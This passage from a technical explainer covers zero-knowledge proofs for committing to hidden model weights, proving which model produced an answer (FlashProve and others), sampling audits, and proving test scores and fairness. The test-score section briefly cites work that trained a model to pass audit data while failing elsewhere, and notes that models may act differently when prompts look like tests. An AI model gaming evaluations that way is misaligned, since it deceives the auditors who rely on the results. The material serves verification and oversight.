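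Poseidon works on field elements instead of bits. Its main step raises a number to the fifth power, which takes three multiplications (for x², x⁴ and x⁵). One application takes about 250 constraints and absorbs two 254-bit elements, each with room for fifteen 16-bit weights. Hashing a billion parameters therefore takes 33 million applications, or about 8.3 billion constraints. Using a whole element for each weight would take 125 billion. Poseidon is also much newer than SHA-256, and cryptographers have spent far less time trying to break it.

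### Opening a polynomial commitment

Many proof systems already turn the weights into a polynomial and commit to it. The lender can publish this commitment in advance and reuse it in every proof. In the sum-check example, the polynomial was W(b) = 3 − b, and the protocol ended with the lender proving from its commitment that W(5) = −2. If the lender published that commitment last year, the proof is about last year's weights, and this link adds almost no work. PANDA, Zhong and colleagues' system for proving that models are robust, takes this approach. Its statements consist of commitments to matrices and an equation relating the matrices, such as A = BC + D.

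However, reusing the commitment can leak the weights. The value W(5) = −2 gives the verifier one equation involving the weights. If a second proof ends at b = 8, the verifier also learns that W(8) = −5, and the line through these two points gives the weights, W(0) = 3 and W(1) = 2. Recovering a polynomial for a billion weights takes far more openings, but each one reveals another equation.

Hash-based commitments have the same weakness, because the spot checks reveal entries of the encoded weights, and enough entries determine the rest. *Sable* (2026) describes a proof system for models with public weights, and puts the limit for its method at about 20,000 proofs if the weights were secret. *Artemis* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) reports leaks of this kind in several published systems. One of them, Icefish, lets a biobank commit once to human genomes and reuse the commitment for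 many studies. After enough studies, an outsider could reconstruct the whole dataset.

Developers can limit how many times a commitment is used. In FlashProve, a provider commits to a model and then proves that responses came from it. According to *Sable*, one commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches, which takes about eight days at one batch per second. The provider then has to publish a new commitment, and should prove that it contains the same weights, because otherwise it could switch models.

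Alternatively, the proof can hide the openings from the verifier. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a separate project by an independent researcher, does this by making the spot-checked entries and their Merkle paths private inputs to the circuit. The circuit then hashes only 123 columns of the encoded weights per proof. One commitment can serve any number of proofs, but the provider must prove once that it is well formed. This took about an hour on a consumer GPU for a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

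### Linking a Pedersen commitment

As with the vectors in a Bulletproof, one Pedersen commitment can hold all the lender's weights, with a generator for each:

C = g1^3 g2^2 h^r.

A modified Groth16 proof contains an element similar to C but with different generators, D = k1^3 k2^2 h^s. The lender must show that C and D contain the same weights. For a short list of weights, it can run the three-message proof of an opening on both at once, with the same random masks and the same challenge c. Its answer for the first weight, a + 3c, must then pass both checks. If D contained a 4 instead of the 3, the checks would require two different answers, a + 3c for C and a + 4c for D.

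This takes one answer per weight, which is far too many for a large model. In 2019, Campanelli, Fiore and Querol published LegoSNARK, whose linking proof stays the same size however many weights there are. Lycklama and colleagues explain that earlier commit-and-prove systems used commitments that depended on the claim or setup, so a different proof system couldn't use them. LegoSNARK made the commitment independent of both, but its linking proof relies on pairings and in practice needs a trusted setup. Linking proofs also work best when the weights lie together and in order inside the proof's own commitments, but modern proof systems scatter and duplicate values to save time.

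Artemis avoids that problem by comparing the weights themselves. It treats them as the coefficients of a polynomial, here w(X) = 3 + 2X.

1. The lender fixes all the values in the circuit and then receives a random β, say 4.
2. The circuit calculates w(4) = 3 + 2 × 4 = 11.
3. The lender proves that the polynomial in the published commitment also has the value 11 at 4.

Two different lists of weights would almost certainly give different values. The circuit starts with the last weight, multiplies by β, adds the weight before it, and repeats these two steps until it reaches the first weight. This takes about one multiplication per weight, so a billion parameters need about a billion multiplications, which is about an eighth of the constraints that Poseidon needs.

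Revealing the value 11 would again give away an equation that the weights satisfy, so the lender masks it with a random number μ that it committed to beforehand. The lender multiplies w(β) by a second challenge α and reveals only μ + αw(β). With μ = 50 and α = 6, this is 50 + 6 · 11 = 116, or 19 modulo 97.

Without α, a lender could cheat by using the weights 3 and 4 in the circuit and hiding the difference in the mask by committing to 50 + 2X instead of 50. Both sides would then equal 53 + 4β. With α, the false mask would have to be 50 + 2αX, but the lender must commit to the mask before it knows α.

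Lycklama and colleagues measured how much each method increases the time needed to prove that a model produced a given output. The second column gives the proving time without a link to a commitment, and the others give multiples of that time. All figures are for a proof system with a trusted setup. Lunar is another linking proof based on pairings.

| Model (parameters) | No commitment | SHA-256 | Poseidon | Lunar | LegoSNARK | Artemis |
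|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST classifier (8,000) | 2.9 s | 26.6 | 18.5 | 1.30 | 1.05 | 1.07 |
| ResNet-18 (280,000) | 55 s | 20.9 | 3.8 | 1.24 | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| MobileNet (3.5 million) | 1,071 s | out of memory | 3.3 | 1.20 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| VGG-16 (15 million) | 459 s | out of memory | 11.7 | 1.15 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| GPT-2 (81 million) | 3,964 s | out of memory | out of memory | 1.15 | 1.04 | 1.08 |

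For VGG-16, Artemis cuts the proving time from about an hour and a half with Poseidon to eight minutes. Hashing adds proportionally more proving time for VGG-16 than for MobileNet because VGG-16 has more weights per unit of computation. A language model uses most of its weights about once per token, so hashing would take up an especially large share of the proving time for a very short answer.

LegoSNARK is slightly faster than Artemis throughout, but Artemis also works without pairings or a trusted setup. In that form, it lengthened the GPT-2 proof by 14%, but verification time rose from 8.5 to 35 seconds.

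Artemis requires commitments that can be added together, and its tests used Pedersen commitments. A commitment to a model may have to hold for years. Given the recent warnings about elliptic curves, a hash-based commitment seems safer, even if the proofs take longer.

### Weights inside the verification key

Some tools skip the separate commitment. EZKL, a widely used toolkit for proofs about machine-learning models, can write the weights into the circuit as constants. The setup then produces a verification key that depends on the weights, and a proof passes only with the matching key. Uddin, Orpita and colleagues (2026) built a fair-lending test for banks this way in *ZK-SR117*, but concede that an examiner cannot independently check the key against weights the bank discloses separately.

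Such a key fixes a model, but only for one circuit. Proofs about accuracy and fairness use different circuits and therefore different keys, and nothing shows that both keys contain the same weights. A bank could prove accuracy with one model and fairness with another. It is also doubtful that the weights stay secret, because they are constants in the public circuit and zero knowledge protects only the witness.

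### What to commit to

Committing to the weights alone is not enough, because the developer can still change other things that affect the output. If the lender's commitment fixed the numbers 3 and 2 but not their order, the lender could swap them and raise the applicant's score from 22 to 23. In a language model, the architecture determines where each weight goes, and the tokenizer determines which numbers stand for which pieces of text. Even with both unchanged, a provider could rewrite the hidden instructions that precede every user's request.

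Song therefore commits to the weights, number formats, tokenizer, hidden prompts and the rule for choosing each token. The commitment contains the weights twice, once as the provider's servers store them and once in the integer form the proof uses, and the setup proof shows that the two match. Without the setup proof, an examiner could have a valid proof about a rounded model but nothing linking that model to the file on the servers. Anything the developer is willing to publish, such as the architecture, can go into the public statement.

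Claims about test scores also need a commitment to the test set, and claims about training need one to the training data. *ZKPROV* (2025), for example, links commitments to a base model, the changes to its weights and a dataset that an authority has certified. The developer can put these commitments under one Merkle root, along with the Pedersen commitments to declared numbers such as training compute. Each proof opens only the branches it needs. Uddin and colleagues propose one such root per supervisory period, covering the versions of the model, the data and the thresholds.

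Proofs that refer to the same commitment describe the same model, even if different companies wrote the proving software. However, the software must be able to open the commitment. A system that calculates modulo a 31-bit prime can't directly use a KZG commitment made for a 254-bit prime. In that case, the developer can publish two commitments and prove once that they contain the same weights. The same method reduces the computation needed for hashing, since a developer could prove once that a Poseidon hash and a polynomial commitment match, then use only the polynomial commitment in later proofs.

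### When to publish

The developer should commit to the model before it learns the test questions, because otherwise it could train on them. A commitment doesn't show when it was made, so the developer has to publish it somewhere that reliably records the date, such as a regulatory filing or a public blockchain. A binding commitment doesn't stop a developer from committing to twenty models and later pointing to the one that passed, so a registry should accept only one commitment per named model and period.

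Tests on a sample of records need a stricter order. Uddin and colleagues propose the following:

1. The bank commits to its whole pool of records, at the same time as it submits the data that the law already requires.
2. A randomness beacon, a public service that issues unpredictable numbers at regular times, publishes a number.
3. The examiner signs a hash of this number, and the result determines which records the bank must use. The bank's proof shows that it took exactly those records from the committed pool.

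Without the first step, the bank could remove awkward records before the draw. The examiner could also cheat by waiting for a number that suits a favoured bank, so the supervisor has to publish the times of all draws in advance. Uddin and colleagues have not built this part, and their experiments used a fixed string in place of the beacon. Deriving the sample from a hash of the commitment would be simpler, but the bank could then try new salts until it got a sample it liked. If one sample in a hundred missed the problem, the bank would need about a hundred attempts.

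Each proof should also include the period's random number in its statement. Otherwise, a bank could resubmit last year's proof after changing its model.

### Updates

Changing a single weight changes the commitment, and proofs about the old model don't apply to the new one. The workshop report *AViD Workshop 2026* describes considerable interest in proving which version of a model is running, because a third party's evaluation may not hold once the model is modified.

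Song's design splits the commitment, so a new hidden prompt changes only the part that holds the prompts and sampling settings. The commitment to the weights stays the same, but the current version still requires repeating the hour-long setup proof.

When the weights themselves change, the developer can prove that they changed only in a permitted way. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity*, give such proofs for updates that are small, that affect few weights, or that have low rank. LoRA, a common way to fine-tune a model cheaply, produces low-rank updates. Suppose the differences between the new and old weights form a matrix with the rows (2, 4) and (3, 6). Both rows are multiples of (1, 2), so the matrix has rank 1, and its polynomial splits into two factors:

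2 + 4Y + 3X + 6XY = (2 + 3X)(1 + 2Y).

The developer commits to both models and to the factors. The verifier then picks a random point, say X = 2 and Y = 5, where both sides equal 88. An update of higher rank would almost certainly fail this check. The saving is large for real models, since a rank-8 update to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries but only about 65,000 numbers in its factors. As Shang and colleagues describe the protocol, however, the verifier sees the values of both committed models at the random point, so each proof leaks an equation about the weights. A practical version would have to mask these values.

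Their test for small updates has a more serious flaw. It adds up all the changes with random plus and minus signs, repeats this with new signs, and accepts if every total is below a threshold. For a permitted size of 1 and an error probability of 2^−40, their formulas give 111 repetitions and a threshold of 8.1, and according to their theorem, no update larger than about 1.09 can pass. But if a developer changes only one weight, by 5, the total is 5 or −5 every time, so the update always passes.

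Even a sound proof of this kind would limit only the form of an update. Shang and colleagues say it can't guarantee benign behaviour, so an auditor still has to test the new version.

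## What does it cost to prove that an answer came from a committed model?

A customer who pays for answers from a large model can't see which model produced them. A routing service might pass the question to a cheaper model and keep the difference, or an attacker inside the provider's servers might alter the reply. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, adds that independent evaluators want to confirm that the model they test is the one the provider serves.

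The prover must show that a public architecture, run with the committed weights on a given input, produces a given output. This computation includes the rules for rounding and for choosing each token. The verifier knows these rules, the architecture, the commitment, the input and the output, but not the weights.

The claim doesn't specify when or on which machine the model ran. A provider that answered with a cheaper model can therefore still prove the claim if the committed model would have given exactly the same answer. The customer loses nothing in that case, but a regulator can't rely on the proof alone to learn what ran on certain chips.

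The early systems ZKML, zkLLM and zkGPT are now mainly of historical interest, because FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026, has overtaken all three in model size and speed. ZKML, published in 2024, took about an hour to prove one run of GPT-2, which has roughly 0.1 billion parameters. Later that year, zkLLM reached 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) describes that size as the plateau for earlier systems. In 2025, zkGPT proved GPT-2 faster. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) objects that zkGPT was a partial implementation for a single token and that zkLLM covered only specific components, such as softmax.

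### Checking a reply that already exists

To generate each token, a language model scores every token in its vocabulary, picks one and adds it to the text, so a reply of 300 tokens takes 300 runs. A circuit that reproduced this process would either grow with the square of the text's length or have to simulate a computer's memory, and both take a lot of computation to prove.

DeepProve avoids this by proving that a finished reply is correct, without retracing how the model wrote it. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is" and the reply is "Paris" followed by a full stop. A single pass over the whole text gives the next-token scores at every position, because each position's scores depend only on the text up to that point. The prover shows that "Paris" has the highest score after "is", and that the full stop has the highest score after "Paris". Under greedy decoding, where the model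 always picks the highest-scoring token, the model must therefore produce this reply.

Ordinary serving software makes the same kind of pass when it reads a prompt, a step called prefill. Prefill processes all the tokens together in large matrix multiplications, which suit the sum-check protocol.

FlashProve also lets the provider send a reply at once and prove it later, when separate hardware recalculates the reply from the record and produces the proof. But 孙 (2026), in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*, points out that a user may receive a malicious reply before anyone detects the tampering, and that nobody can take back information leaked through a reply.

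### How FlashProve works

*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built FlashProve with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's open model with 400 billion parameters.

In the offline phase, the provider takes about 39 minutes to encode the weights and publish a commitment to them, and each customer downloads about 6.5 MB once. The commitment covers roughly 16 million requests, which matches the previous section's limit of 688,127 batches at 24 requests each. A service that proved 100 million requests a day would need a new commitment about every four hours.

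In the online phase, the prover runs the model on the recorded text and keeps a trace of every matrix multiplication, rounding step and non-linear function. It then proves that the trace follows the rules and uses the committed weights. *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统* (杨, 2026) reports about 2,000 sum-checks per request. The security depends on the hash function BLAKE2, not on elliptic curves.

The amount of proving depends on how many weights the model uses for each token. In Maverick, each mixture-of-experts layer contains 128 alternative blocks of weights, called experts. A small component called the router selects one of them for each token, and one further expert processes every token. Each token therefore uses only about 17 billion of Maverick's 400 billion parameters. The trace contains only the calculations that took place, so the proof needs no equations for the experts that the router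 did not select.

The proof must also show that the router selected the right expert, since a dishonest provider could otherwise run whichever expert it liked. Suppose four experts score 5, 9, 2 and 7. The second should run, and a circuit can check this by subtracting every score from 9 and showing that the results, 4, 0, 7 and 2, are not negative. If the provider ran the fourth expert instead, subtracting the second expert's score would give 7 − 9 = −2, which fails a range check. The same kind of check can show that an output token has the highest score in the vocabulary. FlashProve hides which expert ran, because the router's choices would reveal something about the secret weights.

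A dense model uses all its weights for every token, so it would not have this advantage. If proving time is proportional to the active parameters, a dense model with 400 billion parameters would take about 24 times as long per token as Maverick.

The weights take up 232 GB, but the H100, the Nvidia data-centre GPU that the team used, has only 80 GB of memory. FlashProve keeps the weights in the host computer's memory and loads them onto the GPU one segment at a time, so one H100 and about 290 GB of host memory are enough.

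Since the replies already exist, the prover can also collect requests from many customers and prove them together. Proving a single request takes about 58 seconds, but a batch of 24 takes about 223 seconds, or 9.3 seconds per request. The requests in a batch share the spot checks on the committed weights, and the GPU works on parts of several proofs at once.

These two timings fit a fixed time of about 51 seconds per batch plus about 7 seconds per request. For a batch of 64, the same formula gives 510 seconds, which is close to the 531 seconds implied by the speed Razzaq (2026) reports in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*. Under this formula, even an unlimited batch would reach only about 140 tokens per second, compared with 110 for a batch of 24. Larger batches would therefore help little, and Razzaq reports that batches of 64 are unreliable on 80 GB cards.

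A proof for one request is 18.78 MB, which is several thousand times larger than the text it covers but tiny compared with the model's weights. Checking it takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads and 21 seconds on one, so a batch of proofs is checked faster with one thread per proof. If memory allows, 24 threads could check 24 proofs in about 21 seconds.

### What the 110 tokens per second include

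The headline speed counts every token in the window, including the prompt. A batch of 24 requests with 1,024 tokens each contains 24,576 tokens, and dividing by 223 seconds gives 110 tokens per second.

According to 孙's account of the technical report, each proof in the main test checked only one output token, the one directly after the prompt, and showed that it was the committed model's highest-scoring choice. The main test therefore verified 24 output tokens in 223 seconds, about one every nine seconds.

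The team also tested proofs that check every token of the reply and found no measurable difference in proving time. This makes sense because the pass over the window already produces the scores at every position, so checking every token adds only the comparisons. That test checked 39.1 reply tokens per second. If a batch took the same 223 seconds, the average reply was about 360 tokens long.

A buyer should insist on proofs that check every token. An attacker could pass a one-token check by leaving the first token alone and changing the rest. A cheaper substitute model might often pass too. If it agrees with the real model on 80% of first tokens, a one-token check would miss 80% of substitutions, while a check of several hundred tokens would miss almost none.

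To compare proving with ordinary serving, the team ran Maverick on eight H100s with vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, and measured the GPU time that prefill took for the same requests. Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time, or about 94 times as much at the heaviest load they tested. These ratios leave out the time spent writing the reply. Writing a token usually takes more GPU time than reading one, so the ratio to the GPU time for a whole request would be lower, especially for long replies.

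### Short windows, integers and greedy decoding

FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens per request, including both prompt and reply. That is enough for a short question, but a provider's hidden instructions alone can be longer, and a coding agent may read tens of thousands of tokens before it writes anything. Each token would also take more computation to prove in a longer window, because a standard attention layer compares every token with all the earlier ones. A 128,000-token window is 125 times as long as FlashProve's but has about 15,600 times as many pairs to compare.

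The proof covers an integer version of the model, which the team made from public 4-bit weights, but vLLM ran an 8-bit floating-point version. Where the two choose different tokens, an honest provider that served the floating-point version can't prove its reply.

Small disagreements add up over a long reply. If the two versions agreed on 99.9% of tokens, only about 70% of 360-token replies would match throughout. The provider could avoid the problem by serving the integer version itself, if its serving software reproduces the arithmetic exactly. It could also prove a weaker claim, such as that every token's score was within a small margin of the highest. That would allow for rounding errors but also give an attacker some freedom to choose words.

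Greedy decoding is a further restriction, because many services pick tokens at random, favoring those with higher scores. To prove that such a reply came from the committed model, the provider would have to commit to a random seed beforehand and prove that each choice followed from the seed and the scores. If it could pick the seed afterwards, it could try many seeds until the model produced a reply it liked.

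Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress", as Constantin reports, and a window of 1,024 tokens bears that out.

### How other systems compare

VerInf, an open-source system, produced the only earlier proof for Maverick. It took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, so FlashProve is more than 5,000 times faster. But VerInf ran on a DGX Spark, a desktop computer whose memory is roughly a twelfth as fast as an H100's, so much of the difference comes from the hardware. Proof size doesn't depend on hardware, and VerInf's proof was 93.6 GB, about 5,000 times as large as FlashProve's. Checking it took 17.7 hours on 20 processor cores. The two systems did not prove exactly the same task, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

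zkComposer makes zkGPT faster by dividing the work. Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026), in *zkComposer*, found that zkGPT took 147.7 seconds to prove a GPT-2 run on 64 tokens, while the same machine needed 94.55 milliseconds to produce the answer. Proving therefore took about 1,560 times as long as running the model. The machine had 192 cores, but zkGPT stopped getting faster beyond 16 threads, because the threads were waiting for data from memory.

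Sanjaya and colleagues split the model into groups of neighbouring layers and prove each group separately. The prover first commits to the values that pass from one group to the next. The proofs on both sides of a boundary use the same commitment, so the output of one group has to be the input of the next. Once the commitments are made, the proofs are independent, so different cores can work on them at the same time. With twelve groups, proving was 4.83 times as fast as with zkGPT, and splitting the text as well raised this to 6.84 times. A prover with little memory can instead work through the groups one after another, which cut peak memory by a factor of up to 8.1.

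Reusing a commitment can leak the values inside it, as with the lender's weights in the previous section. In zkComposer, the prover avoids this by adding enough random masking in advance to cover every time the proofs open the commitment. The public architecture determines the number of openings, so the prover knows how much masking to add.

Attestable, a start-up that announced $20 million in seed funding in August, is working on longer texts. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* reports that Attestable's system has a window of 16,000 tokens, sixteen times FlashProve's. Like FlashProve, it uses integers for matrix multiplications. The company describes both the window limit and the use of integers as temporary.

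| System | Model (parameters) | Hardware | Tokens per text | Proving speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion, 17 billion active) | one H100, 24 CPU cores | 1,024 | 110 tokens/s |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion, 17 billion active) | one DGX Spark | 1,000 | 0.02 tokens/s |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 (about 0.1 billion) | – | – | 2.9 tokens/s |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | – | – | 1.4 tokens/s |
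| zkGPT | GPT-2 (about 0.1 billion) | 192 CPU cores, 755 GB of memory | 64 | 0.4 tokens/s |
| zkComposer | GPT-2 (about 0.1 billion) | up to 192 CPU cores | – | up to 6.84 times zkGPT |
| Attestable | – | one H100 | up to 16,000 | alpha results only |

Only the comparison between zkComposer and zkGPT is like for like, because Sanjaya and colleagues ran both on the same hardware. DeepProve's speeds can't be ranked against the others because its abstract names neither the hardware nor the size of the Gemma 3 model. Google published Gemma 3 in sizes that differ by a factor of a hundred. DeepProve reached 31 tokens per second by spreading the work over several machines, but that speed is hard to interpret without the number of machines. DeepProve takes 1 to 3.7 seconds to verify a proof, which is less than FlashProve takes, but the models it was tested on are much smaller.

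The column of speeds also doesn't account for model size. Multiplying each speed by the model's active parameters gives about 1.9 trillion multiplications per second for FlashProve and about 0.36 billion for DeepProve on GPT-2, a ratio of about 5,000. This comparison somewhat favors FlashProve, since each token carries more of the fixed work in a small model, but FlashProve is still clearly much faster by this measure.

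### The price of a million tokens

At 110 tokens per second, a million tokens take one H100 about two and a half hours. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour (an assumption, since prices vary a lot), those tokens cost about $7.60. Prefill for the same tokens would cost 8 to 11 cents.

A customer who wants a million verified reply tokens also has to pay for the prompts. At 39.1 reply tokens per second, the proofs take 7.1 hours and cost about $21.

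A million tokens fill 977 windows, and the proofs for those windows total 18.3 GB. Checking them takes 5.7 hours on one thread, or perhaps a quarter of an hour on 24 threads if each thread checks a different proof. A customer with a slow connection may find downloading the proofs more of a nuisance than checking them.

Anthropic's post suggests that before releasing software, a developer could prove that a named model had used at least a million tokens to look for vulnerabilities in a patch and had found none. Any serious software company could afford the GPU time. The main obstacle is the 1,024-token context window, because the model would miss any flaw that depends on code outside it.

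Proving every answer is much harder for a large service. At 9.3 seconds per request, 100 million short requests a day would require about 10,750 H100s just for the proofs.

### Proving one request in a hundred

A provider can reduce the GPU time by proving only a random sample of requests. Proving 1% of requests still takes 72% to 94% as much GPU time as prefill for all of them. Proving one in a thousand would add 7% to 9% to the prefill time. For the service with 100 million requests a day, a 1% sample needs about 108 H100s, and a commitment lasts more than two weeks.

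Suppose a provider cheats on a share f of its requests, and an auditor picks k requests at random. If every proof checks the whole reply and the substitute never writes exactly the same text, the auditor catches the provider with probability

1 − (1 − f)^k.

The number of proofs matters more for catching a cheating provider than the percentage of requests sampled. A 1% sample of a thousand requests has ten proofs, which give only a 65% chance of catching a provider who cheats on one request in ten. A 1% sample of a million requests has 10,000 proofs, which give a more than 99.995% chance of catching even a provider who cheats on one request in a thousand.

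| Share of requests with cheating | Proofs for a 95% chance of detection | Proofs for a 99% chance | H100 time for the 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 | 5 minutes |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 46 minutes |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 7.7 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 | 3.2 days |

These numbers don't depend on how many requests the provider serves. An auditor concerned only with cheating on at least 1% of requests needs less than an hour on one GPU per audit.

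The calculation depends on how the auditor draws the sample. The provider must fix each reply before it learns which requests it will have to prove, for example by signing a hash of the prompt and reply when it replies. The auditor can then draw the sample with a public randomness beacon, as in the fair-lending test. The sample should cover all customers, because a provider might cheat only those who never ask for proofs. The verifier needs the text, so this could expose private conversations to the auditor. The proof could instead refer to a salted hash of the conversation, but the circuit would then have to compute that hash too.

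A missing proof must count as a failure, or a provider caught cheating could blame a broken machine. But rounding differences in the serving software can make honest providers fail too. If an honest provider fails to prove 1% of its replies for this reason, a provider who cheats on another 1% will fail on about 2%. Telling the two apart with 95% confidence either way takes about 1,550 proofs, instead of the 299 needed if honest replies never failed. If 30% of honest replies failed, as in the earlier example, a small amount of cheating would be very hard to detect.

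A fine can make sampling effective even when the chance of detection is low. If 1% of requests are sampled, a provider that saves one cent by swapping the model on a single request has a 1% chance of having to prove that request, so a fine of more than a dollar per detected swap would make cheating unprofitable on average. A real service's fine would presumably be much larger, since the savings on one request are small and the provider's reputation is also at stake.

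Sampling is a poor defence against an attacker who alters one important reply, because a 1% sample misses it 99 times out of 100. The customer can instead ask for a proof of that reply. If the reply fits into the window, the proof takes 58 seconds on an H100 and costs about five cents at the same rental price.

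## Can test scores, fairness and robustness of a hidden model be proved?

Customers and regulators mostly want to know how a model behaves across many inputs, and they can learn little about that from a proof about one answer. For a test score, the developer can prove the model's answer to every question and then prove the count of correct answers. A claim about every input in some region needs another method, because nobody can run a model on infinitely many inputs.

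### Counting correct answers

Suppose a multiple-choice test has 1,000 questions and a pass mark of 900. For each question, the circuit runs the committed model to get its answer a, written as a number from 1 to 4, and compares it with the correct answer k. The prover supplies a mark m and a helper number e, and the circuit checks that

(a − k)e = 1 − m and (a − k)m = 0.

If the answer is correct, a − k is zero and the first equation forces m to be 1. If it is wrong, the second equation forces m to be 0, and the prover satisfies the first by choosing e as the inverse of a − k. For example, if the answer is 3 and the correct answer is 1, then e is 49 modulo 97, because 2 × 49 = 98, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97.

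The circuit then adds up the marks, subtracts 900 and checks that the result fits into seven bits. A score of 912 leaves 12, which fits, but a score of 899 leaves −1, which in a field of realistic size wraps around to a number far too large for seven bits.

The prover can also make a Pedersen commitment to the mark for each question and prove that each one contains the right mark. Anyone can then multiply the thousand commitments to get a commitment to the total score, divide by g^900 to subtract 900, and check one Bulletproof that the result is not negative, as with training compute.

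South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, built the first general scheme for proving test scores. They use EZKL to turn a model into a circuit, prove each output separately, and publish the proofs with a hash of the weights. A customer who later receives an answer can ask for a proof with the same hash, which shows that the answer came from the model that was tested.

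| Model | Parameters | Constraints | Proving one output | Proof size | Proving key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 36,000 | 3.1 s | 15 KB | 390 MB |
| LSTM (an older type of text model) | 29,000 | 496,000 | 35 s | 41 KB | 4.1 GB |
| Generator of face images | 1.1 million | 2.0 million | 142 s | 1.9 MB | 16 GB |
| nanoGPT (a tiny language model) | 250,000 | 9.4 million | 2,781 s | 0.7 MB | 219 GB |

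The number of constraints matters more than the number of parameters, because a model can use the same weight many times. South and colleagues found that the proving key, which has to fit in memory, limited the size of the model more than anything else.

At nanoGPT's speed, proving a thousand one-token answers would take 32 days. FlashProve could now prove a thousand answers from Llama 4 Maverick, which has 1.6 million times as many parameters, one at a time in about 16 hours on one H100. That costs about $50 at the rental price assumed earlier. Proving them in batches of 24 would cut this to about 2.6 hours and $8. The proofs would total 18.8 GB, and checking them would take 5.8 hours on one processor thread.

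A short multiple-choice test is therefore affordable to prove. But each question and its answer must fit into 1,024 tokens, which rules out most tests of AI agents. A coding test also requires a proof that the model's code passes the examiner's checks when run. A zkVM could supply that proof.

### What a proved score reveals

If the developer publishes a separate proof for each question, the verifier sees every answer and can count the correct ones. Competitors can also use the answers to train a copy of the model. To keep the answers private, the developer can produce one more proof, which checks all the others and reveals only the score.

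However, hiding the answers limits what the public can check. South and colleagues give the example of face recognition, where good overall accuracy can conceal much worse results for women and for people with darker skin. Without the individual answers, people can't look for such differences themselves and have to ask the developer for another proof.

Revealing only whether the model passed gives away very little. Uddin and colleagues count at most one bit per claim, so ten claims a quarter reveal no more than 40 bits a year. Publishing exact scores would reveal more.

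### Choosing the questions

A valid proof of a high score can be worthless if the developer knew the test data in advance. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, engineered training data so that a model behaved well on the audit data and badly elsewhere. They could certify an accuracy of over 99% on the audit set for a model that scored below 30% on fresh examples of the same kind. The cryptography worked correctly, since the model did give those answers.

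The remedy is for the developer to commit to the model before a public random number selects the questions, as described earlier. Even a short test then exposes a fraud this large. A model that can answer 30% of the questions in the pool has about a one in 26 million chance of getting at least 18 of 20 right.

Small shortfalls are harder to catch. A model with a true accuracy of 88% has about a 3% chance of scoring 900 or more out of 1,000. A developer who could enter 35 such models would probably pass with at least one, which is another reason to accept only one commitment per named model and period.

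An examiner that writes the questions can also cheat by picking hard ones for a developer it dislikes. It can rule this out by publishing a Merkle root of its whole pool before the draw, then revealing only the selected questions with their Merkle paths. The developer needs to see those questions to produce the proofs, so the examiner can't treat them as unseen when it tests the next model.

Random selection doesn't help if the pool of questions is unsuitable. A test drawn fairly from school exam questions doesn't measure how well a model gives medical advice. A model may also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test.

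### Fair lending

Fairness measures are proved in much the same way as test scores, except that the circuit counts decisions by group. One such measure, the demographic-parity gap, is the difference between two groups' approval rates. If a bank approves 80% of white applicants and 74% of other applicants, the gap is six percentage points.

In ZK-SR117, the fair-lending design discussed earlier, Uddin and colleagues proved this gap for a model trained on American mortgage applications from 2022. The model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. Its four inputs are income, loan amount, debt relative to income, and loan relative to the property's value.

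The proofs cover 32,768 applications in 32 chunks of 1,024. Each chunk took about four seconds to prove, and the verifier checks all 32 proofs, which total 24.8 MB, in less than two seconds. The verifier learns how many applicants the model approved in each group and chunk, and calculates the gap from these counts.

The chunks were necessary because larger sums were inaccurate. When one circuit added up 8,192 decisions, the total exceeded the range for which EZKL had calibrated its tables, and the results were off by 98% on average. Adding the numbers in pairs gave exact results for 64 applications, but with a thousand or more, the software didn't finish preparing the circuit in the time allowed.

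The proved gap was 6.24 percentage points, compared with 6.53 for all 102,477 applications outside the training data of the bank's model. The proof is exact for the sample, but a supervisor still has to allow for sampling error, because a sample of this size can miss the true gap by about 1.1 points either way. An earlier run with only 1,024 applications produced a gap of 14.6 points when the true figure was 9.1.

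Data cleaning made an even bigger difference. One chunk repeatedly failed, and Uddin and colleagues traced the problem to a single application whose loan-to-value ratio was nearly 3,000 standard deviations from the average, apparently a placeholder code. They capped extreme values in all four inputs, which reduced the gap on the unseen applications from 9.1 to 6.5 points. A bank that could choose its cleaning rule after seeing the results could pick one that let it pass, so the supervisor has to fix the rule beforehand.

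The same design also proved the model's calibration error, which measures how far its predicted probabilities differ from what happened. Proving this took about 15 seconds per chunk.

FairZK, an earlier system, handles models with tens of millions of parameters because it calculates a bound on the gap from the weights and summary statistics of the data, without running the model on individual applicants. Zhong and colleagues consider such bounds weaker, and Uddin and colleagues point out that the approach doesn't extend directly to measures such as calibration, which compare individual predictions with outcomes.

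Neither method determines which fairness measure a regulator should use, and a model can pass one and fail another. Demographic parity does not take into account whether applicants could repay, while other measures compare the two groups' error rates.

### Every input in a region

A model is locally robust at an input if no change to that input, up to a given size, alters its decision. A hospital, for example, might want assurance that a typo in a patient's reported symptoms can't change the predicted risk level. Testing a thousand typos wouldn't show that an untested one has no effect.

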